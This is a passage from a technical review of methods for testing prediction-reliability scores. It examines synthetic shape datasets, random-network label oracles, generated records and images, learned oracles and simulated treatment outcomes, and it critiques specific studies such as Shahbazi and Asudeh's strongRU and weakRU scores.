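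The score in this example gives a useful warning, because an error of $320,000 is worse than one of $80,000. But it identifies houses whose prices are hard for anyone to predict, which doesn't show where the model stops being useful. This control matters especially for strongRU and weakRU in regression, since one of their two parts is the spread of the neighbours' values. The correlations for altitudes and prices use the raw squared error, so they can't separate the two explanations.

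Khodagholi and Yousefi show how much comparison with a trivial predictor can reveal about a model. They measured whether two chemical modifications together had more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Their network's mean squared error was 0.0683, while predicting zero every time gave 0.0682. On another set of comparisons, the network got the direction of the effect right in 111 of 137 cases, but only by predicting the more common direction every time. They do not claim to have established a broadly useful reliability score. If a model has learned almost nothing, low error among its retained predictions reflects which cases were retained more than how well the model predicts.

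Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) built this kind of control into the main measure of an earlier clinical test. In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, they tested an unreliability score on data from a registry of more than 40,000 heart patients. The clinical model, the GRACE score, estimates a patient's risk of dying within six months of an acute coronary syndrome. The unreliability score compares this estimate with that of a second model derived from the same training data, and a large disagreement is a warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

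Myers and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The Brier score tends to be lower in groups where few patients die. Predicting the group's death rate for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.02 if 2% die and 0.16 if 20% die. Deaths were rare in the registry, and the reliability score tended to flag patients with a high predicted risk, so the flagged group could have had a worse Brier score for that reason alone. To correct for this, they divided the model's Brier score in each group by the score from predicting that group's death rate for every patient.

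Even after this correction, predictions were slightly but significantly worse for the half of patients with the higher unreliability scores than for the other half. The difference was much clearer for the top 1%, and the model was also worse at ranking these patients by risk. A rival method, the trust score, compares a case's distance to the nearest training examples of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest examples of the other class. It did not find a group with worse predictions in the same data. The results were weaker for a second model, which predicted strokes in hospital. Its normalised error was higher in the top 1%, but not significantly.

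The ranking result needs some caution because patients with similar predicted risks are hard to rank, even if the model's predictions are good. Comparing the flagged patients with unflagged patients at the same predicted risk would help show whether this explains the result.

A new score also has to beat simple alternatives. Jaeger and colleagues tested a range of confidence methods on image datasets under many kinds of change, and none consistently beat the classifier's highest class probability. Shahbazi and Asudeh compare their scores with conformal prediction, class probabilities and other methods on a synthetic dataset with three classes, mostly by colouring the query space according to each method's output. These maps show that the other methods give no warning in some remote or mixed areas, but not which method would find more errors. Testing that would require all the methods to rank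 the same predictions from the same model, and the comparison should include plain distance to the training data.

Some controls rule out a more specific explanation. In *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) build reliability scores from 100 refitted models, because a score from a single split of a small dataset can depend heavily on that split. Averaging 100 models might improve the results by itself, so they also tested an ordinary average of 100 models, without the conformal step, on a set of chest X-rays.

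### Why out-of-distribution benchmarks answer a different question

An out-of-distribution benchmark mixes inputs from the training source with inputs from another source and measures how well a detector separates them. The tester needs only a record of where each input came from, not its true label, so these benchmarks are easy to build for unlabelled inputs. But a detector can separate the two sources perfectly and still be poor at finding errors.

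Suppose a model gets 50 of 500 familiar inputs wrong and 100 of 500 inputs from a new source wrong. A detector that identifies the source perfectly has an AUROC of 1 on a benchmark that measures how well it separates new inputs from familiar ones. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.60, because it flags 400 correct predictions and misses 50 errors. A score that flagged exactly the 150 errors would be ideal for the user, but its AUROC on the benchmark would be 0.55.

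Jaeger and colleagues make the same distinction between an "outlier label" and a "failure label". In their example, a classifier that tells apes from bears receives apes of unfamiliar breeds. People can disagree about whether these apes count as outliers, but not about whether the classifier calls them bears. In their experiments, popular out-of-distribution methods did best when the new images belonged to entirely unrelated classes. For subtler changes, such as new varieties of a known class, the classifier's own confidence was usually better. On one such test with wildlife photographs, plain confidence had a better AURC than a leading distance-based method (0.071 compared with 0.170).

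The two questions are more alike if every new input belongs to a class the model has no label for. Even then, a detector's score depends on how different the new inputs look from the familiar ones. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, point out that benchmarks usually take familiar and new inputs from separate datasets with little overlap, so a detector can succeed by using features that have nothing to do with the labels. They prove that a detector trained without labels must fail if the features it has learned are independent of the labels that matter. One of their examples is a detector for unfamiliar facial expressions whose network hardly responds to the eyebrows and mouth. As a stricter test, they hold out some of the classes within a single dataset, so that the new inputs closely resemble the familiar ones.

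*Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) tests a density-based score on both detecting inputs from new sources and detecting errors on familiar inputs. The score rises where a network has few training examples with similar internal activity, or makes errors on those examples. Averaged over the networks and datasets tested, it was the best of nine methods at detecting new sources, but the entropy of the classifier's probabilities was slightly better at detecting errors on familiar inputs. The differences among the top methods were small, but the relative performance of other methods changed much more between the two tests. A method based on the distance to the nearest class was about level with a Gaussian process at detecting new sources but well behind it at detecting errors.

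Po, the isolation part of strongRU and weakRU, would probably do well on many out-of-distribution benchmarks, since inputs from a distant source have large neighbourhood radii. But that result would only confirm that the radius measures remoteness, which is almost true by definition. The tester needs true labels for remote inputs to find out whether predictions for them are wrong more often.

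## Labels generated from a known rule

A synthetic label oracle is a rule that the tester writes down and uses to label inputs, such as a formula, a shape drawn over the query space or a neural network with random weights. Its labels are correct by definition, and it can label any input with almost no effort. The tester uses the rule to label a training set, fits the model to that set, and then checks the model's predictions against the rule at any query point.

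### Shapes as the truth

Shahbazi and Asudeh built 60 datasets this way, using four shapes and 15 random positions for each. Each dataset has 1,000 training points with two features, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and moved to a position overlapping a shape, such as the outline of a cat. They labelled points inside the shape −1 and points outside it +1. They rescaled both features to run from 0 to 1, spread 6,400 query points uniformly over the resulting square, and labelled them with the same shape in the same position.

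Much of such a square is nearly empty because the features are positively correlated, so the training points form a diagonal band that misses two corners. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the square extends 3.24 standard deviations either side of the centre, about as far as the most extreme of 1,000 points on each feature. An ellipse containing 99% of the inputs then covers only 40% of the square. About 3,800 of the 6,400 query points fall outside the ellipse, in an area with about 11 training points. A random test set of 6,400 points would have about 70 there.

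Shahbazi and Asudeh trained a logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, on one dataset with the cat shape. They divided the square into 100 cells and found that the model failed where the scores were high. On this dataset, F1 fell to nearly zero for strongRU between 0.5 and 0.6. Across the 60 datasets together, accuracy fell and both the false positive and false negative rates rose as either score increased. They report similar results for five types of classifier, including neural networks and random forests.

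Shahbazi and Asudeh also repeated the experiment with training points from uniform, exponential and logistic distributions, and errors again became more common as the scores rose. The uniform version could be a useful control, because its training points cover the whole square and leave no large gaps. The isolation probability Po is based on ranks, so if query points and training points have the same distribution, the ranks spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. About a tenth of the query points then rank above 0.9 and have a Po above 0.5, although Shahbazi and Asudeh expected Po to be low everywhere. These points lie near the edges or in chance gaps, where there is little reason to expect more errors. A chart of errors against Po alone would show whether Po gives false alarms when no region is really sparse. This can't be tested with strongRU, which stays low for most of these points because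 their neighbours agree.

Nobody can reproduce the original datasets exactly from the published description. A covariance matrix lists the variance of each feature and the covariance between them, and the one that Shahbazi and Asudeh print is

$$\Sigma=\begin{bmatrix}6&4\\3&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This is not a valid covariance matrix. The covariance of the first feature with the second is the same as that of the second with the first, so the 4 and the 3 should be equal. Setting both to 3 or both to 4 doesn't solve the problem, because with variances of 6 and 1 the covariance can be at most √6, or about 2.45. A value of 3 would mean a correlation of about 1.22, above the maximum of 1.

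Shahbazi and Asudeh's preprint has the same matrix, so the journal's typesetters probably didn't introduce the mistake. The experiments may still have run, because some software accepts an invalid matrix. By default, the Python library NumPy issues a warning and draws from a different, valid distribution, which for this matrix has a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, depending on the version. The mistake doesn't overturn the results, but anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the distribution of the training points, which determines how much of the square is sparse.

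### Formulas and random networks

A tester can also use an existing formula to generate labels. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a BMI of 25 or more counts as overweight. This rule can label any combination of height and weight, even an implausible one such as two metres and 30 kilograms.

In *Reliability of machine learning models based on data density principles*, a master's project report from Coimbra in Portugal, Sousa (2025) tested three reliability scores on a BMI dataset described as synthetic. Each of its 4,464 records has chest, hip and waist measurements and a BMI that Sousa describes as calculated from those measurements. He gives no formula, and the standard one needs height and weight, which the dataset lacks. The BMI labels therefore came without a rule that could label new inputs.

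Sousa therefore tested the scores on a random 30% of the records. One score was the share of training examples that had the predicted label, with closer examples counting more. Its correlation with whether the prediction was correct was 0.61, compared with 0.34 for a score based on clusters. That is strong for single predictions, but it is evidence about ordinary inputs, which any dataset with recorded labels could have provided. Labels generated from a formula help in sparse regions only if the tester still has the formula.

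The rule can also be a neural network for which the tester chooses the type and a random number generator sets the weights, which leaves more of the rule to chance. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) generates classification problems from networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The network's outputs determine a probability for each class, and the program draws the label at random from these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls the noise in the labels, which is close to zero at 0.01 and much higher at 0.5. Because every new network is a new problem, developers can't gradually fit their methods to a fixed test set.

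Osband and colleagues compared seven methods, including an ordinary network and an ensemble. After tuning, all seven had accuracies between 79.0% and 79.6%, and none was significantly better than the ordinary network at predicting one label at a time. The methods differed clearly when they had to predict ten labels jointly. Osband and colleagues explain why with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Both have a 50% chance of heads on a single toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the first and 50% for the second. A test of single predictions therefore cannot show whether a method predicts 50% because the outcome is random or because the method hasn't learned enough to predict it. With a known rule, the tester can calculate the exact probability of any set of labels and so test joint predictions too.

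These experiments provide little evidence about sparse regions, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. That distribution is the two-feature bell curve from the first section, so 1,000 test inputs contain on average only a third of a point beyond distance 4. A tester could easily add uniform query points, since the network can label those too. But a ReLU network labels remote points in an unusual way. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, its label eventually stops changing and loses its noise in almost every direction. A model that is itself a ReLU network has the right form to extrapolate such a rule, but it may do much worse in remote regions if the true rule is different.

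### Known noise

The shape datasets have no label noise. Neighbours disagree only near the outline of the shape, so Pu, the disagreement part of the two scores, can only measure closeness to a boundary. Real labels often look random because the model lacks a relevant feature. For example, a person who weighs 80 kilograms is overweight at 1.75 metres tall, with a BMI of 26, but not at 1.85 metres, with a BMI of 23. A model that has only weight as a feature can't distinguish the two cases.

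A tester who knows the rule can add noise to the labels and separate it from the model's mistakes. Suppose the program flips 20% of the labels in a dense area where the model has learned the rule perfectly. The model's error rate is then 20% against the noisy labels and 0% against the rule. About two in ten neighbours have flipped labels, which gives an entropy of 0.72, so weakRU is at least 0.72 if Pu is the entropy. A score that high is a useful warning for someone who needs to know the outcome, but a better model could not help.

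A known rule also provides a reference for uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose such a reference. The tester draws a training set of N examples from the known process, fits the model, and records its estimate θ at the query point x, for example the estimated probability of a class. Repeating this with new training sets gives a distribution of estimates, and its spread shows how much the answer depends on which examples the model happened to receive. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) gives the definition as

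$$q_N(\theta\mid x)=\int \mathbb{1}[\theta_{D_N}=\theta]\,dP^N,$$

where P is the process that generates the data and $\theta_{D_N}$ is the estimate from one training set. The indicator is 1 if that estimate equals θ and 0 otherwise.

In a simple case, the true probability of a label is 0.2 and the model estimates it by averaging the labels of nearby examples. With ten such examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.13, and with 1,000 it is 0.013, although the labels are equally noisy in both cases. This comparison is hard to make with real data because nobody can draw fresh training sets at will.

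Jürgens and colleagues used the reference to examine evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over the possible class probabilities. They conclude that these methods do not represent missing knowledge faithfully. According to the summary in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, one family of training objectives has no unique best solution, and the best solution for another family without a penalty term puts all its weight on a single value, so it indicates no missing knowledge.

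Jürgens and colleagues also point out that many applications need only relative uncertainty, meaning that riskier inputs get higher values. Shahbazi and Asudeh claim only this for their scores, so the scores need not match the reference distribution in absolute terms. But a tester could still use that distribution to check the two parts of the scores separately. Po should rise with the spread of the estimates across training sets, and Pu should rise with the true label noise.

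The spread can be small even where the model is badly wrong. In the first section's toy example, where a straight line is fitted to a circle, new training sets would move the line only slightly, so the model would repeat the same wrong prediction at many remote points. A tester who knows the rule should therefore compare a score with both the spread and the model's actual errors.

### From synthetic success to real use

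The shape experiments are evidence about real predictions only if several other things are true. Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On the synthetic datasets, errors were more common where the scores were higher.
2. Real labels in sparse regions follow rules similar to the synthetic ones.
3. Real models fail in these regions much as the tested models did.
4. Distance between inputs is as meaningful in real data as in the synthetic data.
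5. Therefore, errors will be more common where the scores are higher in real use.

The synthetic result is fairly secure, because the labels are correct and there are plenty of query points in sparse regions. Testing five types of classifier makes it less likely that the result depends on one kind of model. The assumption about distance is more doubtful. In the shape datasets, both features help determine the label, but a loan dataset may have twenty features, and an applicant can be far from everyone else on features that have nothing to do with repayment. A tester can study this by adding irrelevant features to the synthetic data and checking how quickly the scores get worse.

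The assumption that the synthetic rule is similar to the real one is the hardest to check, because sparse regions have few real labels to compare it with. Agreement in dense regions doesn't help much, since very different rules can agree there.

An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose every training point lies within distance 1 of either (−2, 0), where all labels are −1, or (2, 0), where all labels are +1. The model predicts −1 to the left of the vertical axis and +1 to the right. A crude reliability score flags every query point more than 1.5 from both centres. The tester spreads query points uniformly over the square from −5 to 5 and considers two possible rules. In the first, the true boundary is the vertical axis, and in the second, the label is −1 within 1.5 of (−2, 0) and +1 everywhere else.

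| | The line is the true rule | The circle is the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the training data | none | none |
| Share of query points flagged | 86% | 86% |
| Error rate among unflagged points | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate among flagged points | 0% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 0% | 43% |

The training data, the model and the scores are the same in both columns. If the tester chooses the line, every warning is a false alarm. If the tester chooses the circle, every error is flagged. More training points from the same two clusters would not help decide between the rules.

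The cat shape works much like the circle. It is bounded, so every point far enough outside it has the label +1, but logistic regression draws a straight line and assigns −1 to everything on one side, up to the edge of the square. Unless the cat fills that side, the model must mislabel some points in the sparse area. A more flexible model can also assign −1 too far out if the shape reaches the edge of the training data and ends just beyond it.

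Shahbazi and Asudeh defend warnings in sparse regions by citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm works well for every possible distribution. If labels outside the data were completely arbitrary, any model would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question. Real rules are seldom so arbitrary. A house larger than any in the training data probably costs more than a small one nearby, and a model that has learned this may extrapolate well. In the worked example, the data don't support the remote predictions under either rule, but the rule determines whether those predictions are wrong.

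### Varying the rule

The best reply to this objection is to test many rules and report how much the results vary. Shahbazi and Asudeh partly do this by using four shapes, each in 15 positions. But the resulting 60 datasets are less evidence than they may seem, because different positions of the same shape, such as the cat, are not independent rules. If results for the same shape have a correlation of 0.5, then by the usual formula for clustered samples, the 60 datasets are equivalent to only 60/(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 7.5 independent ones when estimating an average. Separate results for each shape would be more informative than the overall average.

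Osband and colleagues checked how far their results depended on the rule. They kept the tuned methods fixed and generated new problems from networks with seven types of unit and hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. For single predictions, the methods' relative performance was similar when the new networks resembled the original ones. When the networks were very different, the correlation could be negative, meaning that methods that did better on one set of problems tended to do worse on the other. For joint predictions, the correlations stayed high across a wide range of networks. Without varying the rule, the researchers could not have shown that the single-prediction results depended on it much more than the joint-prediction results did. All of these rules were random neural networks, so even the joint-prediction results might not hold for other kinds of rule.

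For a density-based score, the tester should include some rules on which it is expected to do poorly. Simple extrapolation works well on straight lines and wide bands that continue to the edge of the square. Heavy noise in the middle of the data causes errors that isolation can't detect. A score that does well only on bounded shapes may still be useful, but the user needs a reason to think the real labels change just outside the data.

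*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses the Neural Testbed as a "unit test", a programmer's term for a quick check that a piece of code works in a simple case. Osband and colleagues consider success on such a simple problem no great achievement, but think failure may reveal a basic flaw. This is a sensible way to use synthetic labels, but failure counts against a score only if the model made errors that the score was supposed to detect. A density score that finds no errors under the line rule has not failed, because the model made none.

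### Three Gaussians and a remote point

From the three-class synthetic dataset on which they compare methods, Shahbazi and Asudeh argue that conformal prediction fails at remote points. The training data come from three Gaussian distributions (two-dimensional bell curves), one for each of the classes red, blue and orange. A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier, which fits a bell curve to each class, makes the predictions. For classification, conformal prediction returns a set of labels that should contain the true one. At one remote query point it returned only orange, whether they asked for 80%, 90% or 95% confidence. Shahbazi and Asudeh count this as a failure and report that weakRU correctly flags the point. (They first describe the point as lying in an uncertain region, and then as an outlier that does not.)

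They argue that orange is right only if the true boundary matches the classifier's. That is correct, but the dataset is synthetic, so the truth should be known. If the three Gaussians are the true rule, they determine the probability of each label at every point, even remote ones.

A simpler example has one feature and two equally common classes. Class A is centred on 0 and class B on 3, and the query point is at −5, far to the left of nearly all the data.

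| True distributions | More likely label at −5 | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, both with standard deviation 1 | A | 290 million to 1 |
| Bell curves with standard deviations 1 (A) and 2 (B) | B | 45 to 1 |
| Heavy-tailed curves (Student's t, three degrees of freedom) | A | 5.7 to 1 |

With two equal bell curves, the label at −5 is practically certain, and a set containing only A is correct. If B's curve is wider, B is the more likely label even though its centre is farther away, because the wider curve falls off more slowly. A classifier that estimates both widths from the dense data can predict this without any examples near −5. Only the heavy-tailed curves leave much real doubt about the label, and that doubt increases farther out.

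If the three Gaussians generate the true labels even at the remote point, and the classifier has fitted them well, conformal prediction probably gave the right answer there and weakRU raised a false alarm. A reader can't calculate the label because Shahbazi and Asudeh don't give the Gaussians' means and covariances. If the Gaussians don't apply that far out, some other rule has to supply the label, and Shahbazi and Asudeh don't state one. To show that conformal prediction fails there, a tester would have to state the rule, draw many remote query points, and count how often the conformal sets miss the true label.

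They also fault conformal prediction for returning empty sets between the classes at 80% confidence. Empty sets can easily occur when the classifier is more accurate than the target requires. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, the method can leave the most ambiguous points without any label and still include the true label for 80% of inputs. The empty sets appear where the classes overlap, so a user could read them as a warning.

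### Uniform query points in many dimensions

All the shape datasets have two features, which makes it easy to cover the query space evenly. With many features, uniform query points stop being useful, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional cube is in its corners. For an even number of features d, the largest ball that fits inside the cube fills a share

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,(d/2)!}$$

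of its volume. The table gives this share for three values of d. The last column assumes independent features that follow a standard normal distribution, and a cube that again extends 3.24 standard deviations either side of the centre.

| Features | Share of the cube inside the ball | Expected among 6,400 uniform points | Uniform points farther out than 99.9% of ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
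| 2 | 79% | 5,027 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 16 | about 70% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 0.00016 | about 96% |

With 20 features, nearly every uniform query point is more isolated than the most isolated training examples. Po is therefore close to its maximum almost everywhere, which leaves hardly any low-scoring points to compare with the high-scoring ones. The average error rate would be the error rate in the corners of the cube, where most features have extreme values at once. Shahbazi and Asudeh use uniform query points only for the shape datasets and the road network, which all have two features, and not for their credit card dataset, which has 20.

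The rules extend easily to more features. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022), for example, uses a version of the Neural Testbed with ten features and 200 training examples. Only choosing the query points is difficult, and a tester with a known rule can choose them by distance instead of volume. For example, the tester can multiply the distance of ordinary inputs from the centre by 1, 1.25, 1.5 and so on, label the new points with the rule, and compare the error rates at each step. With 20 independent normal features, an ordinary input lies about 4.5 from the centre. Multiplying by 1.5 moves it to about 6.7, roughly as far out as the most extreme input in 1,000. This method provides plenty of points at every level of isolation, but only in directions the data already take. The tester also needs some query points with combinations of values that the training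 data lack, like those in the empty corners of the two-feature square.

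## Labels made by generative and learned models

A hand-written rule labels every input correctly, but the rule and the inputs may have little in common with the real problem. A tester can get closer to the real problem by fitting a model to real data and using it to label inputs. This gives an unlimited supply of labeled inputs that resemble real ones, but some of the labels are wrong and the tester usually can't tell which.

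Models can provide labelled test data in three ways. A generative model, which learns to imitate a dataset, can produce complete records, each with an input and a label. An image generator can start from a label and generate a matching image. Or the tester can choose the inputs and label them with a learned oracle, which is a model fitted to labelled data.

### Complete records from a generator

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) introduces 3S testing, a method for testing predictive models on tables such as loan or patient records. The tester trains a generative model on the real test set, uses it to produce many records from one group of people, and measures the predictive model's accuracy on those records.

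A small group's own records give a very noisy estimate of accuracy. With 21 people and a true accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The generator can reduce this noise even though it has no information beyond the test set. If income depends on age and education in much the same way in every group, the generator can learn that pattern from the large groups and needs only a few records to learn how the small group differs. The estimate becomes steadier, but it will be wrong if the small group doesn't follow the common pattern.

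The trade-off appears in results for Adult, the income dataset that Shahbazi and Asudeh also use. For one type of model, gradient-boosted trees, the table compares estimated accuracy in five racial groups with accuracy on a much larger set of real records. In this version, the generator learned from the predictive model's training set.

| Group's share of the data | Average error with generated records (points) | Average error with the real test set (points) |
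|---|---|---|
| 86% | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 9% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 7.7 |

Real records were clearly better for the largest group, and generated records were better for the three smallest. The results also depend strongly on the choice of generator. Van Breugel and colleagues normally use CTGAN, a neural network designed for tables. When they replaced it with a normalizing flow, the average errors for the five groups rose to between 16 and 27 points, although a standard measure of the distance between real and generated data rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. CTGAN's own error in that comparison was nearly 18 points for one group.

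A reliability score applies to a single query point rather than a group, and one of their experiments comes close to this case. They generated records similar to a particular person's and used them to estimate a model's performance near that person. Across ten randomly chosen people, the estimates for a neural network were off by an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for estimates from the ten nearest real test records. The worst errors were 0.48 and 0.60 respectively, so for at least one person neither estimate was much use.

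### Likely and unlikely records

Van Breugel and colleagues also sort generated records by how unusual they are. The generator turns a list of d random numbers, its noise vector, into a record. The numbers follow a standard normal distribution, so a sphere around the origin contains any chosen share α of the noise vectors if its radius is

$$r_\alpha=\sqrt{F^{-1}_{\chi^2_d}(\alpha)},$$

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Successive values of α divide the noise into shells, and records from the outer shells count as unlikely. (The formula printed for the experiment keeps everything inside each sphere, which would mix unlikely records with likely ones. The surrounding text describes shells.)

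Van Breugel and colleagues tried this on SEER, an American cancer register, with a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer patient will die. The model's performance was stable on likely records but highly variable, and sometimes poor, on unlikely ones. A tester using a density-based reliability score should expect this pattern. But they describe no comparison with real patients in the tail, so the experiment can't distinguish between a model that does badly on unusual patients and a generator that gives those patients the wrong outcomes.

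The length of the noise vector is also an unreliable measure of isolation. Suppose the data form two equal clusters on a line with a gap between them, and a continuous generator maps a single random number onto that line, from left to right. The generator has to send half the noise to each cluster, so it maps the middle of the noise distribution into the gap. Records in the gap therefore have the shortest noise vectors and are rated the most likely, although hardly any real data lie there. Measuring each record's neighbourhood radius directly from the training data would be a safer way to test strongRU or weakRU on generated records.

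### Images drawn to match a label

A segmentation model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image. Labelling real images for this task is slow, and the most dangerous road conditions are hard to photograph. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, instead generated images to fit existing labels. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a class mask for each image, to train an add-on that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a street scene to fit a given mask. They then took masks from the Cityscapes validation set and added words such as "in snow" or "in night" to the prompt. The method needs no real photographs of those roads in snow or darkness.

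To check the synthetic images, they ran 40 segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on those images and on real photographs of the same conditions. Each model's score measures the overlap between predicted and true areas. The table gives the correlation across the 40 models between scores on synthetic images and scores on real ones, for the default generator and for a larger one, SDXL.

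| Real condition | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Indian roads | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Unaltered Cityscapes images predicted performance in fog about as well as images from the default generator did, with a correlation of 0.78. At night, the correlation for synthetic images was more than twice that for unaltered ones. So the method was most useful where conditions differed most from the training data.

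But these correlations compare models with one another. They show which model performs best in snow, whereas a reliability score has to show which of one model's predictions are wrong. The correlations were also much weaker for some classes. For cars they were between 0.61 and 0.78 in every condition, but the correlation was 0.03 for walls in fog and −0.16 for bicycles on Indian roads.

In another experiment, they used the synthetic images to rescale each model's confidence, then measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on real images. The gap shrank for 72.5% of the models on Indian roads and for 90% to 100% in the four other conditions. Rescaling with real images from the same conditions worked better.

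The labels are correct only if the generator follows the mask. If it draws a hedge where the mask has a wall, a segmentation model that recognises the hedge is marked wrong. The labels also depend on whether a road under snow still counts as road, and Loiseau and colleagues assume that it does.

They also studied how realistic test images need to be. They inserted objects that the models had no class for, such as tigers and bathtubs, into Cityscapes images and measured how well each model's uncertainty picked them out. Here the labels were made after the insertion, by another model that traced each object's outline. The automatic process produced 23,040 images, from which they selected 656 by hand for realism. Detection results on the selected images had correlations of around 0.8 with results on real photographs of unexpected objects, and the correlations were somewhat weaker with all the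 images. When they used the same images to train a detector, the selection made no clear difference.

A model can react to the visible edge of a pasted object instead of the object itself, and a test would then wrongly count that as a response to the object. As a control, Loiseau and colleagues inserted synthetic cars, and the models responded to them much as they did to real cars. Unrealistic images can even be less useful than unaltered photographs. For fog, a set of standard artificial corruptions correlated with real performance at only 0.70, less than the unaltered photographs did.

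### Learned oracles

With a learned oracle, the tester can choose inputs that are as isolated as the test requires. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) uses such oracles to compare methods that search for good designs, such as a robot's proportions or a superconductor's formula. Each method receives a fixed set of past designs with their measured values and has to propose better ones. The tester then needs a value for each proposed design, even if nobody has ever made it.

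Six of the eight tasks have exact answers, which come from a simulator, a training run or a complete table of measurements. For the other two, drug molecules and superconductors, a random forest predicts the values. On held-out data, the superconductor model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.92 with measured critical temperatures. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such models may not always be accurate, but accept them because laboratory experiments would make the benchmark impractical.

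They also explain why a search method should not just fit a model to its data and look for the design with the highest predicted value. The search tends to find designs far from the data for which the model's prediction is wrongly high. The random forest that scores the proposals is also a fitted model, so it can make mistakes on unfamiliar designs too. A random forest for regression averages the values of training examples, so it can't predict a value above the highest one in its training data, and its prediction stops changing far enough out in any direction. It would therefore underestimate the critical temperature of a new material that set a record.

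### Fitted where the data are dense

In all these methods, the generator or oracle had few examples from sparse regions to learn from, so its labels are likely to be worst where the tester needs them.

Bad labels can make a reliability score look better than it is. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions everywhere, and an oracle independently mislabels 2% of inputs in dense regions and 30% in sparse ones. A tester who counts every disagreement as a model error will measure an error rate of 11.6% in dense regions and 34% in sparse ones. Any score that detects sparse regions will then appear to predict errors, although the model is no worse there.

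If the oracle and the model make the same mistakes, the test has the opposite problem and counts correct warnings as false alarms. In the previous section's two-cluster example, an oracle trained on the same clusters as the model will probably separate them with the same straight line. It then agrees with the model everywhere, so every warning looks like a false alarm, even if the true boundary is the circle and half of the flagged predictions are wrong.

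One reply is to train several generators and see how much their results differ. Van Breugel and colleagues start each from different random weights, estimate the model's accuracy with each, and report the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real test set and contained the true accuracy more often. For groups with fewer than ten real records, the intervals became 10 to 20 points wide, a useful sign that the tester needs more data. But this method only detects errors that differ between generators. In the two-cluster example, ten generators could all place the boundary on the same line, which would make the interval narrow and wrong. Combining different types of generator should help somewhat, though they would still share the same data.

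Trabucco and colleagues rely on giving the oracle much more data than the methods under test. This works if the additional examples reach the regions that are sparse for the tested model, but on a bell curve they don't reach very far. With n examples from the first section's two-feature distribution, the expected number beyond distance r is n exp(−r²/2), which falls to 1 at

$$r=\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

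For 1,000 examples this distance is 3.7, and for 100,000 it is 4.8. A hundred times more data therefore gives the oracle an advantage in a ring about one standard deviation wide and very little beyond it. The corners of the square from −5 to 5 are 7.1 from the centre, and an oracle would need about 72 billion examples before we would expect even one to fall that far out. Real data often have heavier tails, in which case the advantage extends further.

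The most convincing test of generated data is a comparison with real cases that the generator has never seen. Van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator on American prostate cancer patients, gave it the distribution of a few features among British patients, and used it to estimate how accurate several models would be in Britain. Its estimates differed from the results on real British records by an average of 2.3 points, while those from the unadjusted American test set were off by 25.8. In a similar test with Covid-19 patients in southern and northern Brazil, the average error was 4.5 points, but the estimate for a neural network was off by 17.8.

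These checks are good evidence about the populations they cover, which have plenty of real records. To learn about sparse regions, a tester could hold out the most isolated labelled examples instead of random ones, refit the oracle without them, and count how many it labels correctly. If it gets 45 of 50 right, its estimated accuracy there is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. For inputs more remote than any of those examples, the tester still has to trust the oracle without a check.

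### Simulated outcomes on real inputs

Researchers who estimate treatment effects have long used artificial labels. A patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes, and the effect on that patient has no true label even in a dense region. Researchers usually keep the features of real patients and simulate both outcomes with a formula.

Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, show how much can depend on the formula. (CATE, the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect for patients with given features.) They examined the field's standard benchmark, which uses 25 features of 747 infants from a real trial. The expected outcomes without and with treatment are

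$$\mu_0(x)=e^{(x+A)\beta},\qquad \mu_1(x)=x\beta-\omega,$$

where β is a set of random coefficients and A and ω are constants. Earlier papers had found that TARNet, a neural network, was far better on this benchmark than causal forest, an established statistical method.

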